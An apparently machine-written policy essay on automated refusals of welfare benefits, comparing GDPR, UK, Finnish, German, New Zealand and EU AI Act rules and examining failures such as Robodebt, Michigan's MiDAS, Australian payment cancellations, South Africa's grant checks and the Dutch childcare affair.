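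The ministry already automated some benefit decisions before the new law. One use that began on 1 July 2026 keeps Upston's promise and still shows why a discretion test is not enough. Under the New Zealand Gazette's *Notice Under the Social Security Act 2018* (2026), software has since then reviewed two benefits for people who raise children whose parents have died or cannot care for them. If the carer confirms online that nothing has changed, the payment continues. If the carer doesn't reply by the deadline, the software suspends it. (The notice cites the subsection that the bill was meant to repeal, so either Parliament changed that clause or the reference is out of date.)

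Checking whether a reply has arrived takes no judgment, but working out why it hasn't may take a lot. The same division applies in the medical reviews that start on 30 November. The ministry must suspend the benefit if updated evidence doesn't arrive, but it may extend the deadline for "a good and sufficient reason", normally only if the claimant makes contact in time. Unless they are in hospital or another exemption applies, claimants too unwell to open the letter may therefore be suspended under the automatic rule, without the human judgment they would get if they were well enough to phone.

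### Practices banned whoever signs

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits a short list of practices regardless of who makes the decision, whereas Article 22 and the discretion tests allow a decision if the right person makes it. The ban on live face recognition by the police, the best known, has exceptions that require outside authorisation. The bans on social scoring and some crime prediction have no such procedure and have applied since February 2025.

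Social scoring means using AI to evaluate or classify people over time, based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics. The Act bans it if the score leads to bad treatment in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from, or to bad treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour. Ranking people is not itself forbidden, so a tax office may use errors in old returns to choose which new ones to check. But a welfare agency could break the ban if it rated claimants' honesty by their behaviour on social media and cut payments to those with low scores, even if an official approved every cut.

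The other ban covers systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling them or assessing their personality. "Solely" refers here to the evidence behind the prediction, not to whether a human took part in the decision, as it does in Article 22. Adding an official therefore doesn't take a system outside the ban, though adding facts might. The Act allows AI to support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to the crime.

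Legislators have good reason to disregard a reviewer's signature in these cases. A reviewer can correct a misread payslip, but if the wrong is treating someone as a suspect because of their age and neighbourhood, confirming that those details are accurate does not correct it.

The bans are narrow, though. An agency accused of social scoring can argue that its data is relevant to the benefit, and a police force can add one weak fact to a profile and argue that it no longer relies on profiling alone. Regulators will have to check how much the added fact changes the predictions. If the system flags the same people with and without it, the predictions still depend on the profile alone.

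### One refused claim under all three designs

In a hypothetical case, Ana applies for income support as a single parent. Her former partner, Tom, still gets his bank statements at her address and sleeps there three nights a week to look after their son. If they live together as a couple, the office must count his wages, and Ana gets nothing. The office's program matches the addresses, classifies them as a couple and refuses the claim.

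Under Article 22 the refusal is an automated decision with a legal effect, so the office needs a law that authorises it. That law may also have to meet the stricter test for sensitive data. In 2022 the EU's highest court held that publishing the name of someone's partner can reveal their sexual orientation, and a finding that two named people are a couple can reveal it too. The same question arises for a British office, because the looser British rule does not extend to sensitive data. British courts may take the 2022 judgment into account but don't have to follow it.

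The SCHUFA reasoning suggests that the office is still making an automated decision if an official signs the refusal after seeing only the words "probable couple: 91%". If the official first phones Ana, learns where Tom spends the rest of the week and asks for his lease, the decision is no longer solely automated, even if the official still refuses the claim.

The discretion tests can give uncertain answers. Deciding whether two people are a couple takes judgment. Australian social security law, for example, requires officials to consider the pair's finances, household, social life, sexual relationship and commitment to each other. But German courts fully review how officials apply most vague terms of this kind, so the office has no margin of assessment in the legal sense, and section 35a might not prohibit automating the decision.

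A separate provision governs Germany's social benefits. It allows automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case, and requires the office to consider relevant facts from the claimant that the automated process would miss. Ana's explanation of the childcare arrangement is such a fact, provided the form has space for it.

German law also makes part of the question easier to automate. It presumes that partners intend to support each other if, among other grounds, they have lived together for more than a year or live with a child they share. A program can check a birth record and two registered addresses, but the presumption applies only once someone has established that Tom lives with Ana rather than just visiting, which those records cannot show.

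The AI Act's bans do not cover the refusal, because the office used address data to check who lives where and was not predicting a crime. They would apply if the program then referred Ana for criminal investigation because young single mothers in rented flats fitted its profile of a fraudster. An official's approval would not make that referral lawful. The shared address, unlike the profile, is a fact about her own case, though it is weak evidence.

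| Law | The program refuses alone | An official signs without checking | An official hears from Ana and decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Barred unless a law authorises it | Probably the same | Allowed |
| UK, Articles 22A–22D | Allowed with safeguards, unless it uses sensitive data | Probably the same | Allowed |
| Finland, 2023 rules | Barred, because the couple question needs individual consideration | Open to challenge, because nobody assessed the question | Allowed |
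| New Zealand, bill as introduced | Allowed once the ministry approves the system | Allowed | Allowed |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Not banned | Not banned | Not banned |

Finland's approach fits Ana's case best because it requires a person only for the question that needs one. An official would decide whether she and Tom are a couple, and the software could then check her income, work out the rate and issue the decision. The office should leave the couple question blank for the official to fill in, as it could with the reason for a refusal, because a busy official may leave a pre-filled "couple" unchanged.

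## What happened when benefits were refused, cut or reclaimed automatically

Ana's refusal is a made-up example, but governments have let software refuse, cancel and reclaim real benefits, and inquiries and courts have since examined what went wrong. We can test the controls against their findings by asking which controls would have stopped each office's mistake.

### Robodebt: debts calculated from an average

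From 2015 the Australian government ran a scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover overpaid welfare benefits. It covered payments going back to 2010–11, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, the country's banking regulator. Software compared the income people had reported with tax office data, and the government issued debt notices where the two seemed to differ.

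The comparison was faulty because benefits depended on a person's earnings in each fortnight, while the tax data covered much longer periods. The scheme estimated fortnightly earnings by income averaging, which spreads a person's earnings evenly across the whole period.

In an invented example, Mia works casual shifts in a shop. Her benefit is A$500 a fortnight, minus 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$150 in that fortnight. She has no shifts in 16 of the year's 26 fortnights and earns A$1,950 in each of the other ten. She reports all her earnings, and the office pays her correctly.

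| Per fortnight | 16 fortnights without work | 10 fortnights with work |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$0 | A$1,950 |
| Correct benefit, which Mia received | A$500 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings | A$750 | A$750 |
| Benefit implied by the average | A$200 | A$200 |
| Apparent error | A$300 too much | A$200 too little |

The fortnights without work produce a debt of A$4,800, although Mia owes nothing. If the average were a fair estimate, the office would also owe her A$2,000 for the fortnights she worked, which would still leave a false debt of A$2,800. Averaging is reliable only for people who earn about the same every fortnight. An expert who reported to the royal commission explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that the method was especially unsuitable for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

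Estimates of the scheme's reach differ. *Accountability and justice*, which argued for a royal commission, estimated that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million. The later Labor government counted more than 500,000 victims, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

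After-the-fact review did not stop the scheme. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* reports that tribunal members struck down the use of averaging in numerous individual cases. But the government went on averaging other people's incomes. Public criticism was heavy by the end of 2016, yet the government did not announce until November 2019 that it would stop raising debts solely from averaged income. In 2020 it settled a class action and reduced every debt based on averaging to zero, according to the summary of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme.

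In her July 2023 report, the commissioner, Catherine Holmes, called the scheme a "crude and cruel mechanism" that was "neither fair nor legal", according to SBS. Her commission heard that officials had ignored serious questions and advice about its legality, Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) and The New Daily (2023) reported. It also heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. Holmes found that removing people from the process was a key factor in the harm.

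Even so, requiring an official to sign each notice would have achieved little if the official saw only the averaged figure. A sole-basis rule would have worked better, because it would have let the office use averaged tax data as a reason to ask about Mia's earnings but required payslips or other evidence to establish a debt. Requiring prior approval for the whole scheme could also have stopped it, provided the approver was independent enough to act on the legal doubts.

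### Michigan: fraud findings without staff

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS, which decided, with no staff involved, whether claimants had committed fraud. Government Technology reported that the agency had acknowledged that MiDAS falsely accused about 20,000 people before August 2015. Some of the cases dated back to 2007.

The system flagged 53,633 cases as fraud in less than two years. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the state reviewed some of them and found that 93% were wrong. That rate covers only the cases reviewed and may not hold for all 53,633.

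The agency had also made about 28,000 fraud findings with some human involvement. By May 2017 it had reviewed 14,454 of them and reversed 6,872, or 47.5%, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). These findings had a much lower error rate than the fully automated ones, although the agency may have given staff different kinds of cases.

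Almost half of the findings were still wrong, largely because the agency had averaged wages here too. Suppose someone earns $650 a week for the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses the job and claims benefits for the other seven. Averaging the $3,900 across the quarter gives $300 a week, so the claimant appears to have hidden wages in every week of the claim. Averaging accounted for 72% of the reversals. Without those cases, the reversal rate would have been about 20%.

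The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice. The benefits agency then reversed these fraud findings unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown of wages, which the agency often struggled to get. Some of the reversals may therefore reflect missing evidence rather than proof that the claimant was honest. But fraud requires an intention to deceive, which a mismatch between two wage figures can't show.

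In August 2015 the agency stopped making fraud findings automatically and reserved them for trained staff. In August 2017 it announced that it had finished its review to find the people it had wronged and was refunding more than $20.8 million, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). Bridge Michigan, a news site, reports that the system flagged 40,000 people with valid claims, twice the agency's figure for the fully automated period.

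Requiring a human finding from the start would probably have prevented many of the false accusations. The reversals in the other group suggest that Michigan also needed a rule against averaging, because staff could reach a wrong finding from the same bad evidence.

### Cancellations after Australian law had changed

A human was involved in each of the 985 unlawful payment cancellations that Australia's ombudsman investigated in 2025. The payments were cancelled under the Targeted Compliance Framework, which penalises job seekers who repeatedly miss appointments or fail to complete other required tasks. After a third penalty in the strictest phase, job seekers lost their whole payment and had to wait four weeks before reapplying.

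Before the software cancelled a payment, an official at Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, considered whether the person had a reasonable excuse. If the official recorded that there was none, the software cancelled the payment immediately. Until April 2022 this matched the law, under which the decision-maker "must" impose the penalty. Parliament then changed the word to "may". After that, an official also had to consider whether cancellation was appropriate, for instance when someone had missed a morning appointment but turned up later that day.

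Nobody changed the software, and officials never considered the new question. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) traces this to a series of assumptions. Policy staff at the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) thought its lawyers understood the automation, while the lawyers thought the policy staff understood the amendment. Services Australia asked about the removal of "must", but DEWR replied that it intended no change to existing processes. Quality checks missed the error because the people running them held the same belief.

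Outside lawyers raised the problem in September 2023 while advising on another matter. DEWR received draft advice in March 2024 and paused the cancellations that July, almost ten months after the first warning. The ombudsman concluded that the department had passed the risk to job seekers.

The cancellations affected 964 people, far fewer than Robodebt did, but many were badly placed to cope. First Nations people made up 46% of those affected but about 16% of the employment service's users, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). Almost a quarter of those affected had a recorded vulnerability, such as homelessness or mental illness.

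By 1 December 2025 the government had repaid 604 people A$872,963.80. The average, about A$1,445, is close to four weeks of benefit for someone with a partner. That leaves little to cover late rent or borrowing, and people who wanted more had to find old records to prove their losses. The ombudsman found this neither fair nor reasonable. The final number of unlawful cancellations may also be much higher, because a newspaper analysis cited in the ombudsman's second report puts cancellations under another provision above 300,000.

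Dual control would not have helped, because a second official would have answered the same question about the excuse. The software needed a separate field for an official to decide whether to cancel and give a reason. The system's approval should also have lapsed when the law changed, so that someone had to check the software against the new wording. DEWR's *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* describes plans to remove automated decisions in 2026 "where required by law" and to consider circumstances such as the risk of homelessness before any cut.

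### South Africa: separating the software from the rules

South Africa introduced its Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020, during the pandemic, and initially paid unemployed adults R350 a month. From the start, the social security agency checked applicants against bank records and government databases. Critics often say that the number of recipients fell from 16 million to 5.6 million, as legal scholar Mark Gaffley does in *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (Wits University, 2026).

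That comparison mixes two kinds of figure. The 16 million are people who benefited at some point in the grant's early stages, while the 5.6 million are approvals after new regulations took effect in April 2022. The High Court's judgment has figures that are easier to compare.

| Month | Applications | Approvals | Share approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | 15.8 million | 10.9 million | 69% |
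| April 2022 | 8.1 million | 5.6 million | 69% |
| March 2023 | 14 million | 8.3 million | 59% |

Approvals almost halved in April 2022 because applications did; the software still approved the same share of applicants. The regulations had lowered the income threshold to R350 a month and required everyone to apply online. After a legal challenge, the government raised the threshold to R624 that August, and applications recovered even though the automated checks continued.

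However, the approval rate doesn't rule out wrongful refusals by the software. The April regulations also made the bank check decisive whenever it conflicted with the databases. People who couldn't apply online, or who expected a refusal and gave up, don't appear in the rate. The mix of applicants may also have been different after the change, so the figures can't show how many eligible people the checks refused.

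Other evidence also suggests that the checks made many errors. The bank check counted any deposit as income. If a woman with no income received R700 from her sister for a funeral, she would be over the threshold and lose that month's grant. Some people shared an account with relatives, whose deposits would also count. The databases were out of date, so a person could remain listed as employed or studying long after they had stopped. A 2021 report by a South African research unit suggested that old employment data alone could lead the agency to reject 35% of eligible claimants, or about 4.5 million people. That was an estimate based on the age of the data, and nobody had counted the refusals.

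Two campaign groups, the Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants, took the government to court. In January 2025, Judge Twala found the automated checks unfair and unreasonable (*Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, 2025). He held that income means money a person receives regularly from work or investments, so a one-off gift does not count. He also concluded that the state kept using the bank check to reduce the number of recipients and save money. The government had estimated that 18.3 million people had too little to live on, but budgeted for 10.5 million.

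The state appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 (Roberts, 2026). The judges reserved their decision, according to GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*. The state's lawyers argued that the checks prevent fraud and that anyone wrongly excluded can appeal. They also warned that replacing automation with human intervention would cause "administrative paralysis" in a system with about 15 million people on it.

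The warning about paralysis has some merit. In March 2023 the agency turned down about 5.7 million applications. If officials spent five minutes on each, they would need 475,000 hours a month, which is the work of more than 3,000 full-time staff. Finding out what each deposit was for would take longer.

The argument about appeals is weaker. Under the regulations, people who appealed could not submit new evidence, so the woman with the funeral money could not have explained it. The state has conceded that this must change. The campaigners told the appeal court that 99% of appeals failed, according to allAfrica (2026). Because appellants could not add evidence, that figure is little guide to whether the original refusals were right.

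The agency could fix much of this without reviewing every refusal by hand. Its software could prompt applicants to explain an unusual deposit before refusing them, and send only the disputed cases to staff. The agency could also stop treating a name in an old database as enough to prove income.

### The Netherlands: when officials took part

In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, officials rather than software made the decisions that ruined people. From 2013 the tax authority selected benefit applications for manual checks using a risk model that learned from past cases. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the officials who checked these applications received no explanation of why the model had scored an application as risky.

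Officials then stopped payments and demanded money back under a very strict reading of the law. A parent who had received €8,000 but could not prove she had paid the last €300 of her own share of the costs might have to repay all of it. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading until October 2019. The affair harmed tens of thousands of parents, many with a migrant background, and the government resigned over it in January 2021.

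The model was only part of the cause. Investigators also suspected whole groups of families because they had used a particular childminding agency, and the rule requiring full repayment harmed families regardless of how they had come to investigators' attention.

Officials already had to give prior approval, so adding that requirement could not have solved the problem. The authority needed a ban on using nationality as a sign of risk. Officials also needed to know why a case had reached them, and they needed the power to reclaim €300 instead of €8,000. Some of them saw that the results were harsh, but they had little room to depart from the rule as long as the courts supported it.

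### The United Kingdom: is selection an adverse action?

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has been testing a machine learning model that selects claims for its Targeted Case Review, a large programme of checks on Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, the department told the press that staff still decide whether to change or stop a payment. The department says the reviews have already prevented £1.7 billion in incorrect payments.

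Selection for review exposes someone to investigation, which makes it an adverse action under the definition used so far. The DWP might object that selection takes nothing away from the claimant. When it began asking banks to identify accounts that may break benefit rules, it stressed in *Government unleashes £1.2 billion crackdown as part of anti-fraud drive* that "A flag does not indicate fraud or wrongdoing". Any benefits system also has to check some claims, and a random check would burden the person selected just as much.

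Being selected for review affects claimants before any official reaches a decision. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) demands documents from them with minimal explanation, according to the campaign group Big Brother Watch in *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*. Most of these claimants have done nothing wrong, since only 21% of reviews find a payment error, according to Administrative Fairness Lab research reported by IBTimes UK. For some applicants, selection can also affect when money arrives. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* lists the timeliness of payments among the effects the department considered when it assessed a different model, which refers requests for advance payments for checks.

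Selection is therefore best treated as adverse, though much less severe than a suspension. Requiring an official to approve every selection would probably add little, because the official would know hardly anything about the claim until the review started.

A good model could reduce the number of needless reviews. At a hit rate of 21%, the department must review 100,000 claims to find 21,000 errors, and 79,000 people go through a review needlessly. If a model raised the rate to 35%, the department would find the same number of errors in 60,000 reviews, of which 39,000 would be needless.

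However, the remaining reviews might fall more heavily on some groups. In February 2024 the department analysed an earlier fraud model and found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. These disparities don't prove that the model is unfair, because error rates may differ between groups. To find out, the department could review a random sample of claims as well as those the model selects, since reviewing only the selected claims would miss errors in the rest. If disabled claimants made up 40% of the model's selections but only 20% of the errors in the random sample, the model would be sending too many of them for review.

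As with any request for documents, an official should try to reach claimants who miss the deadline before their payments stop.

### Why adding an official would not have been enough

The six cases differ in which step the software took alone, so they also differ in how much an official's approval could have achieved.

| System | What happened without a person | Would an official's approval alone have helped? |
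|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Software inferred an overpayment from averaged income | Only if the official had asked for better evidence |
| Michigan's MiDAS | Software found that a claimant had committed fraud | Partly, since findings with human involvement were wrong less often |
| Australian cancellations | Software stopped the payment once an official rejected the excuse | Only if the official had to decide on the cancellation itself |
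| South African grant | Software checked income and refused the application | Yes, for unexplained deposits, but at great cost |
| Dutch childcare benefit | Software selected the application for a check | No, because officials already made the decisions |
| UK claim reviews | Software selects the claim for review | Probably not, because the official would know little about the claim |

In most of the cases, the software did what its designers intended, and the fault lay in the rule or the data. A clerk who averaged Mia's income by hand would have produced the same false and equally unlawful debt. The same is true of a South African clerk who counted every deposit as income. The Australian cancellations differ because they became unlawful only when Parliament changed the law and the software stayed the same.

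Automation made these faults much larger. If an official had needed an hour to calculate each of Robodebt's 433,000 debts, the work would have taken about 270 years of full-time labour. A manual scheme on that scale would have been expensive enough for someone to ask whether the debts were real, and the staff calculating them might have noticed that they made no sense. Software removed both of these checks. Limits on daily volume, which can stop an agent from sending thousands of faulty letters, could have partly replaced them.

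### What the cases can tell us about present AI

The four systems that refused, cancelled or reclaimed payments relied mainly on fixed rules and database matches, so they are poor evidence of how often a current language model would misjudge a claim. They became famous because they failed, so they also do not give an error rate for automation in general. None of the inquiries had a comparison group of similar claims that officials had decided without software.

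Better AI could have prevented some of these errors. A language model could read Mia's payslips, or an applicant's explanation of a funeral payment, which the older systems could not use. It could also compare a new statute with a description of the software and flag that "must" had become "may". But a model instructed to treat averaged income as proof would still have produced false debts, and might have written more convincing letters about them. Australia's aged-care tool shows how an office can also prevent its staff from using what they know, whatever software it has.

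Wrong refusals could be harder to find when a language model makes the decisions. Once Michigan's agency knew that averaging wages had caused its errors, it could check each case for averaged wages and reverse the finding. A language model may misread one claimant's payslip and another's medical letter, and no common rule would lead investigators to both mistakes. An office that lets a model refuse claims would need to keep the documents the model used and record which version made each decision. Otherwise it might learn that thousands of refusals were wrong but be unable to identify them.

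## The case for and against banning automated refusal of benefits

One response to failures like Robodebt is a rule that software may grant a benefit but only a person may refuse one. The rule would keep much of the speed of automation. Its wording would determine whether it protected anyone, because officials took part in several of those failures.

### Four rules that people call a ban

Someone who calls for a ban on automated refusals may have any of four rules in mind.

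| Rule | What it forbids | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-off rule | Issuing a refusal without a human | An official signing a refusal that software prepared |
| Sole-basis rule | Refusing with a system's output as the only ground | A refusal that other evidence supports |
| Exclusion rule | Using AI in refusals at all | AI for tasks that don't affect the outcome, such as reminders |
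| Objective-condition rule | Automated refusal, unless the claimant fails a condition that takes no judgment to check | Software refusing an adult benefit to a 16-year-old |

Suppose Leila applies for housing support, which is open to people with an income below $2,000 a month. A program adds up the deposits in her bank account, gets $2,300 and proposes refusing her application. But $600 of that is her flatmate's share of the rent, which Leila passes on to the landlord, so her income is $1,700.

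Under the sign-off rule, an official could refuse Leila after seeing only the $2,300 figure. The sole-basis rule would make the official check her payslips, which show the lower figure. Under the exclusion rule, an official would add up the deposits by hand and might make the same mistake. The objective-condition rule might not help either, because although the limit is a plain number, someone has to judge which deposits count as income.

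The exclusion rule is also harder to apply than it looks, because an office doesn't know which claims it will refuse until it has assessed them. Keeping AI out of refusals therefore means keeping it out of every assessment. The office could let a program grant the clear cases first and pass the rest to officials, but the program would still influence every refusal by choosing which claims officials saw.

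### Why back payment may come too late

The best-known legal argument for checking before a payment stops comes from *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), in which the US Supreme Court held that New York could not end someone's welfare payments without first offering a hearing. Justice Brennan wrote that stopping aid during a dispute may deprive an eligible person of "the very means by which to live". He added that having to spend the day finding food makes it harder for that person to challenge the welfare office.

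New York City officials were already deciding benefit cases before *Goldberg*, although people sometimes cite the ruling as if it required a human decision. A caseworker discussed any doubts with the recipient, a supervisor had to agree, and a more senior official reviewed the file on request. The court objected that recipients could not speak to the person deciding their case or question the witnesses against them. Its reasoning therefore supports a right to be heard before the money stops, which is more than the sign-off rule provides.

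Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the court declined to require the same hearing before the government stopped disability benefits. It weighed three factors:

- the private interest at stake;
- the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure, and how much another safeguard would reduce it;
- the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard.

The court reasoned that disability benefits did not depend on financial need, so most recipients could better withstand a gap in payments. Brennan pointed out in his dissent that the Eldridge family had lost its home to foreclosure.

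A refusal of income support weighs heavily on the first *Mathews* factor, the private interest at stake. The second factor depends on how many errors an official would catch, and the third on what the official's time costs. *Mathews* therefore supports requiring an official to approve any refusal of benefits that people live on, provided the officials really check. It gives little support to a ban on all automated refusals, which would cover even minor benefits such as a small discount on a parking permit.

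Both cases concerned people who were already receiving payments, and the Supreme Court has not settled whether first-time applicants have the same protection. The difference also matters in practice, because an office can keep paying an existing claimant while an official looks into a doubt, but would have to make a new applicant an interim payment that it might never get back.

### Why appeals correct so few errors

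In a hypothetical example, 100,000 people claim a benefit and 70,000 of them are eligible. A program wrongly refuses 3% of the eligible claimants, or 2,100 people. If 10% of them appeal and 80% of the appeals succeed, the office corrects 168 of the errors. The other 1,932 people get nothing unless they apply again.

People who don't appeal a refusal probably differ from those who do. Depression can qualify someone for support and also stop them from opening the refusal letter, and a homeless applicant may never receive the letter.

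If the office counted only successful appeals, it would also underestimate its rate of wrongful refusals, putting it at 0.24% of eligible claimants when the true rate is 3%. Wrongful grants are easier to find because the office is still paying those people and can check their files and ask them for documents, whereas it is no longer in contact with the people it wrongly refused.

The table includes two scenarios in which an official checks each refusal before it goes out. In one, the official catches half of the errors. In the other, the official signs each refusal in about a minute and catches 2% of the errors.

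| | No official | Official catches half | Official catches 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals issued | 2,100 | 1,050 | 2,058 |
| Appeals | 210 | 105 | 206 |
| Errors corrected on appeal | 168 | 84 | 165 |
| Errors never corrected | 1,932 | 966 | 1,893 |

A careful official who checks refusals before they take effect halves the number of people who wrongly go without benefits. Appeals alone would achieve the same reduction only if more than two-thirds of wrongly refused claimants appealed, up from one in ten. This is a strong argument for finding errors before a refusal takes effect.

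This is a weak argument for requiring a signature, because the hurried official spares only 39 more people than the program alone. A signature might make matters worse if claimants who see an official's name assume that someone considered their case properly, and so appeal less often. If the appeal rate fell from 10% to 7%, 1,943 errors would go uncorrected, slightly more than with no official.

Critics are right that a nominal signature changes nothing, but this counts against the sign-off rule only when that rule stands alone. If officials were also barred from refusing a claim solely on the basis of the automated output, a hurried official would have to find a payslip or make a phone call before refusing, and could no longer finish in a minute. The office would have to pay for more staff to provide this protection.

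### Reasons, and someone to answer for them

Some supporters of a ban care less about the number of errors than about how a government should treat someone it turns down. They argue that a person who loses a benefit deserves an explanation from someone who has to defend it.

Danielle Citron, an American law professor, made an early case for this in *Technological Due Process* (2008). In one of her examples, programmers had encoded more than 900 incorrect rules in Colorado's benefits system. In effect they had changed the law without telling anyone, and caseworkers applied the incorrect rules. Citron wanted systems to keep audit trails and hearing officers to explain in detail why they relied on a computer's decision. She also opposed automating decisions that call for discretion. These proposals fit the sole-basis rule and the objective-condition rule, and they allow software to be used in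 the rest of the work.

EU law has developed in a similar direction. The contributor on EU law in Zußner and Wang argues that when the website blocked the restaurant owner's application, it denied her the right to be heard and breached the duty to give reasons. He also cites a ruling by the EU's highest court that someone must re-examine an automated result "by non-automated means" before an authority takes a measure against a person. That ruling concerned the automated analysis of communications data, so applying it to benefits is an argument by analogy. The requirement covers only measures that harm the person, and an official who signs without looking at the case does not meet it.

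Instead of banning automated refusals, other legal systems give people rights they can invoke, which help the claimants who would have appealed anyway. The Chinese contributor to the same collection describes a privacy law that lets people demand an explanation of an automated decision that significantly affects them, and reject the decision if it was made without a human. He argues that this law binds public authorities as well as companies. In France, an authority must tell people which data an algorithm used and how it weighted them, but only if they ask.

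Aziz Huq, another American law professor, doubts that people should have a general right to a human decision. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), he examines four possible grounds for one, including accuracy and people's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, and finds that none justifies a general right. He would prefer a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision", judged by a standard that includes due process, privacy and equality.

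Huq's doubts are persuasive when a person would add nothing, because an official who only reads out the computer's result gives no better reasons than the computer. But a system can be well calibrated across 70,000 claims and still be wrong about Leila's flatmate. Leila needs a way to explain the $600 before the refusal, and a court case about calibration would be slow and expensive for someone who can't pay the rent. Software might soon be able to process her explanation and correct the sum. The remaining reason to involve a person would then be that a person can be questioned and dismissed.

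Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson offer a different reason in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019). They argue that in a democracy, people who judge others should be open to judgment themselves. A benefits official could lose their job and claim the same benefit next year, but a program could not. The argument has some force when an official must decide whether a claimant made a reasonable effort to find work, but very little when the official only has to check whether the claimant is 18.

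### Officials make mistakes, and delay does harm

One objection to any ban is that officials also get claims wrong. Suppose officials working without software would wrongly refuse 5% of the 70,000 eligible claimants, or 3,500 people. An exclusion rule would then produce 1,400 more wrongful refusals than the program did. A sign-off rule with careful officials would reduce wrongful refusals to 1,050, because an error would have to get past both the program and the official. In this example, the objection therefore succeeds against the exclusion rule but not against the sign-off rule.

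Discrimination is a harder problem, because officials might correct the program's errors for some people more than for others. If the 2,100 errors fall equally on two groups, and officials catch 60% of them in one group and 30% in the other, 420 people in the first group and 735 in the second are still wrongly refused. Both groups are better off than with the program alone, but the officials have created an inequality between them. An office could test for this by giving officials the same wrong refusal under different names.

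Delay also harms applicants, and this was State Senator Christopher Cabaldon's main argument for his Californian bill, SB 1248. Applications for CalFresh, the state's food assistance, and Medi-Cal, its health coverage for people on low incomes, can take weeks or months. In a statement in the California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 1248* (2026), he also said that automation in Medicaid programmes had raised successful renewals by 21.6 percentage points and cut procedural denials (those for missing paperwork or a missed deadline) by 8.3 points. Automation can therefore prevent refusals as well as cause them.

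This objection is strongest against rules that slow down grants. If the program in the example wrongly grants 3% of the 30,000 ineligible claims, it proposes 68,800 grants and 31,200 refusals. At ten minutes each, checking the refusals takes 5,200 hours, compared with almost 16,700 for all 100,000 claims. The office can pay most eligible people at once and still have an official check every proposed refusal. If the officials are careful, the checks take about five hours for each wrongful refusal they prevent.

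Governments might also respond to a ban in ways that hurt claimants. Justice Black, dissenting in *Goldberg*, predicted that if officials could not easily take people off welfare, they would take longer to let anyone on. An office under a sign-off rule could similarly leave doubtful claims undecided. A ban therefore needs a deadline for deciding claims, after which the claimant gets an interim payment or a senior official takes over the file.

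Some claimants are better off with a quick refusal. A 16-year-old who applies for an adult benefit gains nothing by waiting three weeks for an official to confirm their age, and could use the time to apply for the right benefit. The objective-condition rule exists for such cases, but the evidence for an objective condition can be poor. In South Africa, for example, an old database listed applicants as employed when they were not. An office could limit automated refusals to those based on facts that the claimant has just stated and confirmed. The website would show the 16-year-old the date of birth they typed and ask whether it is right. A refusal for a missed deadline could not be automated unless the claimant had confirmed missing it.

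### Canada's one-way visa system

Canada's immigration department has used a one-way design for visitor visas since 2018, when it began sorting applications from China and India with software. In 2022 it extended the system to all visitor visa applications from outside Canada. The software uses rules that the department derived partly from past decisions. It can find a routine applicant eligible, but an officer then checks for criminal or security problems and makes the final decision. Officers assess all other applicants in full. The department says the system never refuses an application or recommends refusal.

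The department's published Algorithmic Impact Assessment placed the system at level II, which allows software to refuse people on its own. The department has therefore set itself a stricter limit than the score requires. It deserves credit for this, but it could drop the limit without changing the score.

A ban on automated refusals doesn't stop the software from affecting who gets refused. Applicants it doesn't approve may wait longer, and a visa could arrive too late for a wedding. If past officers were too suspicious of a certain kind of applicant, rules derived from their decisions may keep sending similar people to the slow queue. People in that queue couldn't complain under the ban because they haven't received an automated refusal.

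The queue may also influence the officials who work on it. In the benefits example, only 2,100 of the 31,200 claims that the program doesn't grant come from eligible people, so an official who refused them all unread would be right 93% of the time. After a few weeks, an official might reasonably come to treat a claim's place in the queue as evidence against the claimant, even though the program had made no recommendation.

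An office can reduce this effect by making the program more cautious about granting claims. Suppose the program grants only the 50,000 clearest claims, all of them correctly. The other 50,000 then include 20,000 from eligible people, and an official who refused everyone would be wrong 40% of the time. The officials would have good reason to read each file, but the reviews would take about 8,300 hours instead of 5,200, and 20,000 eligible people would have to wait.

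The office could also mix claims that the program has already granted into the officials' queue. Adding 2,000 of them at random, without marking them, would raise the share of eligible people in the queue from about 7% to 12%. The office could pay those 2,000 claimants immediately and use the officials' decisions only as a test. A high refusal rate among them would show either that the program grants too many claims or that the officials have become too suspicious, and experienced staff could read the files to find out which.

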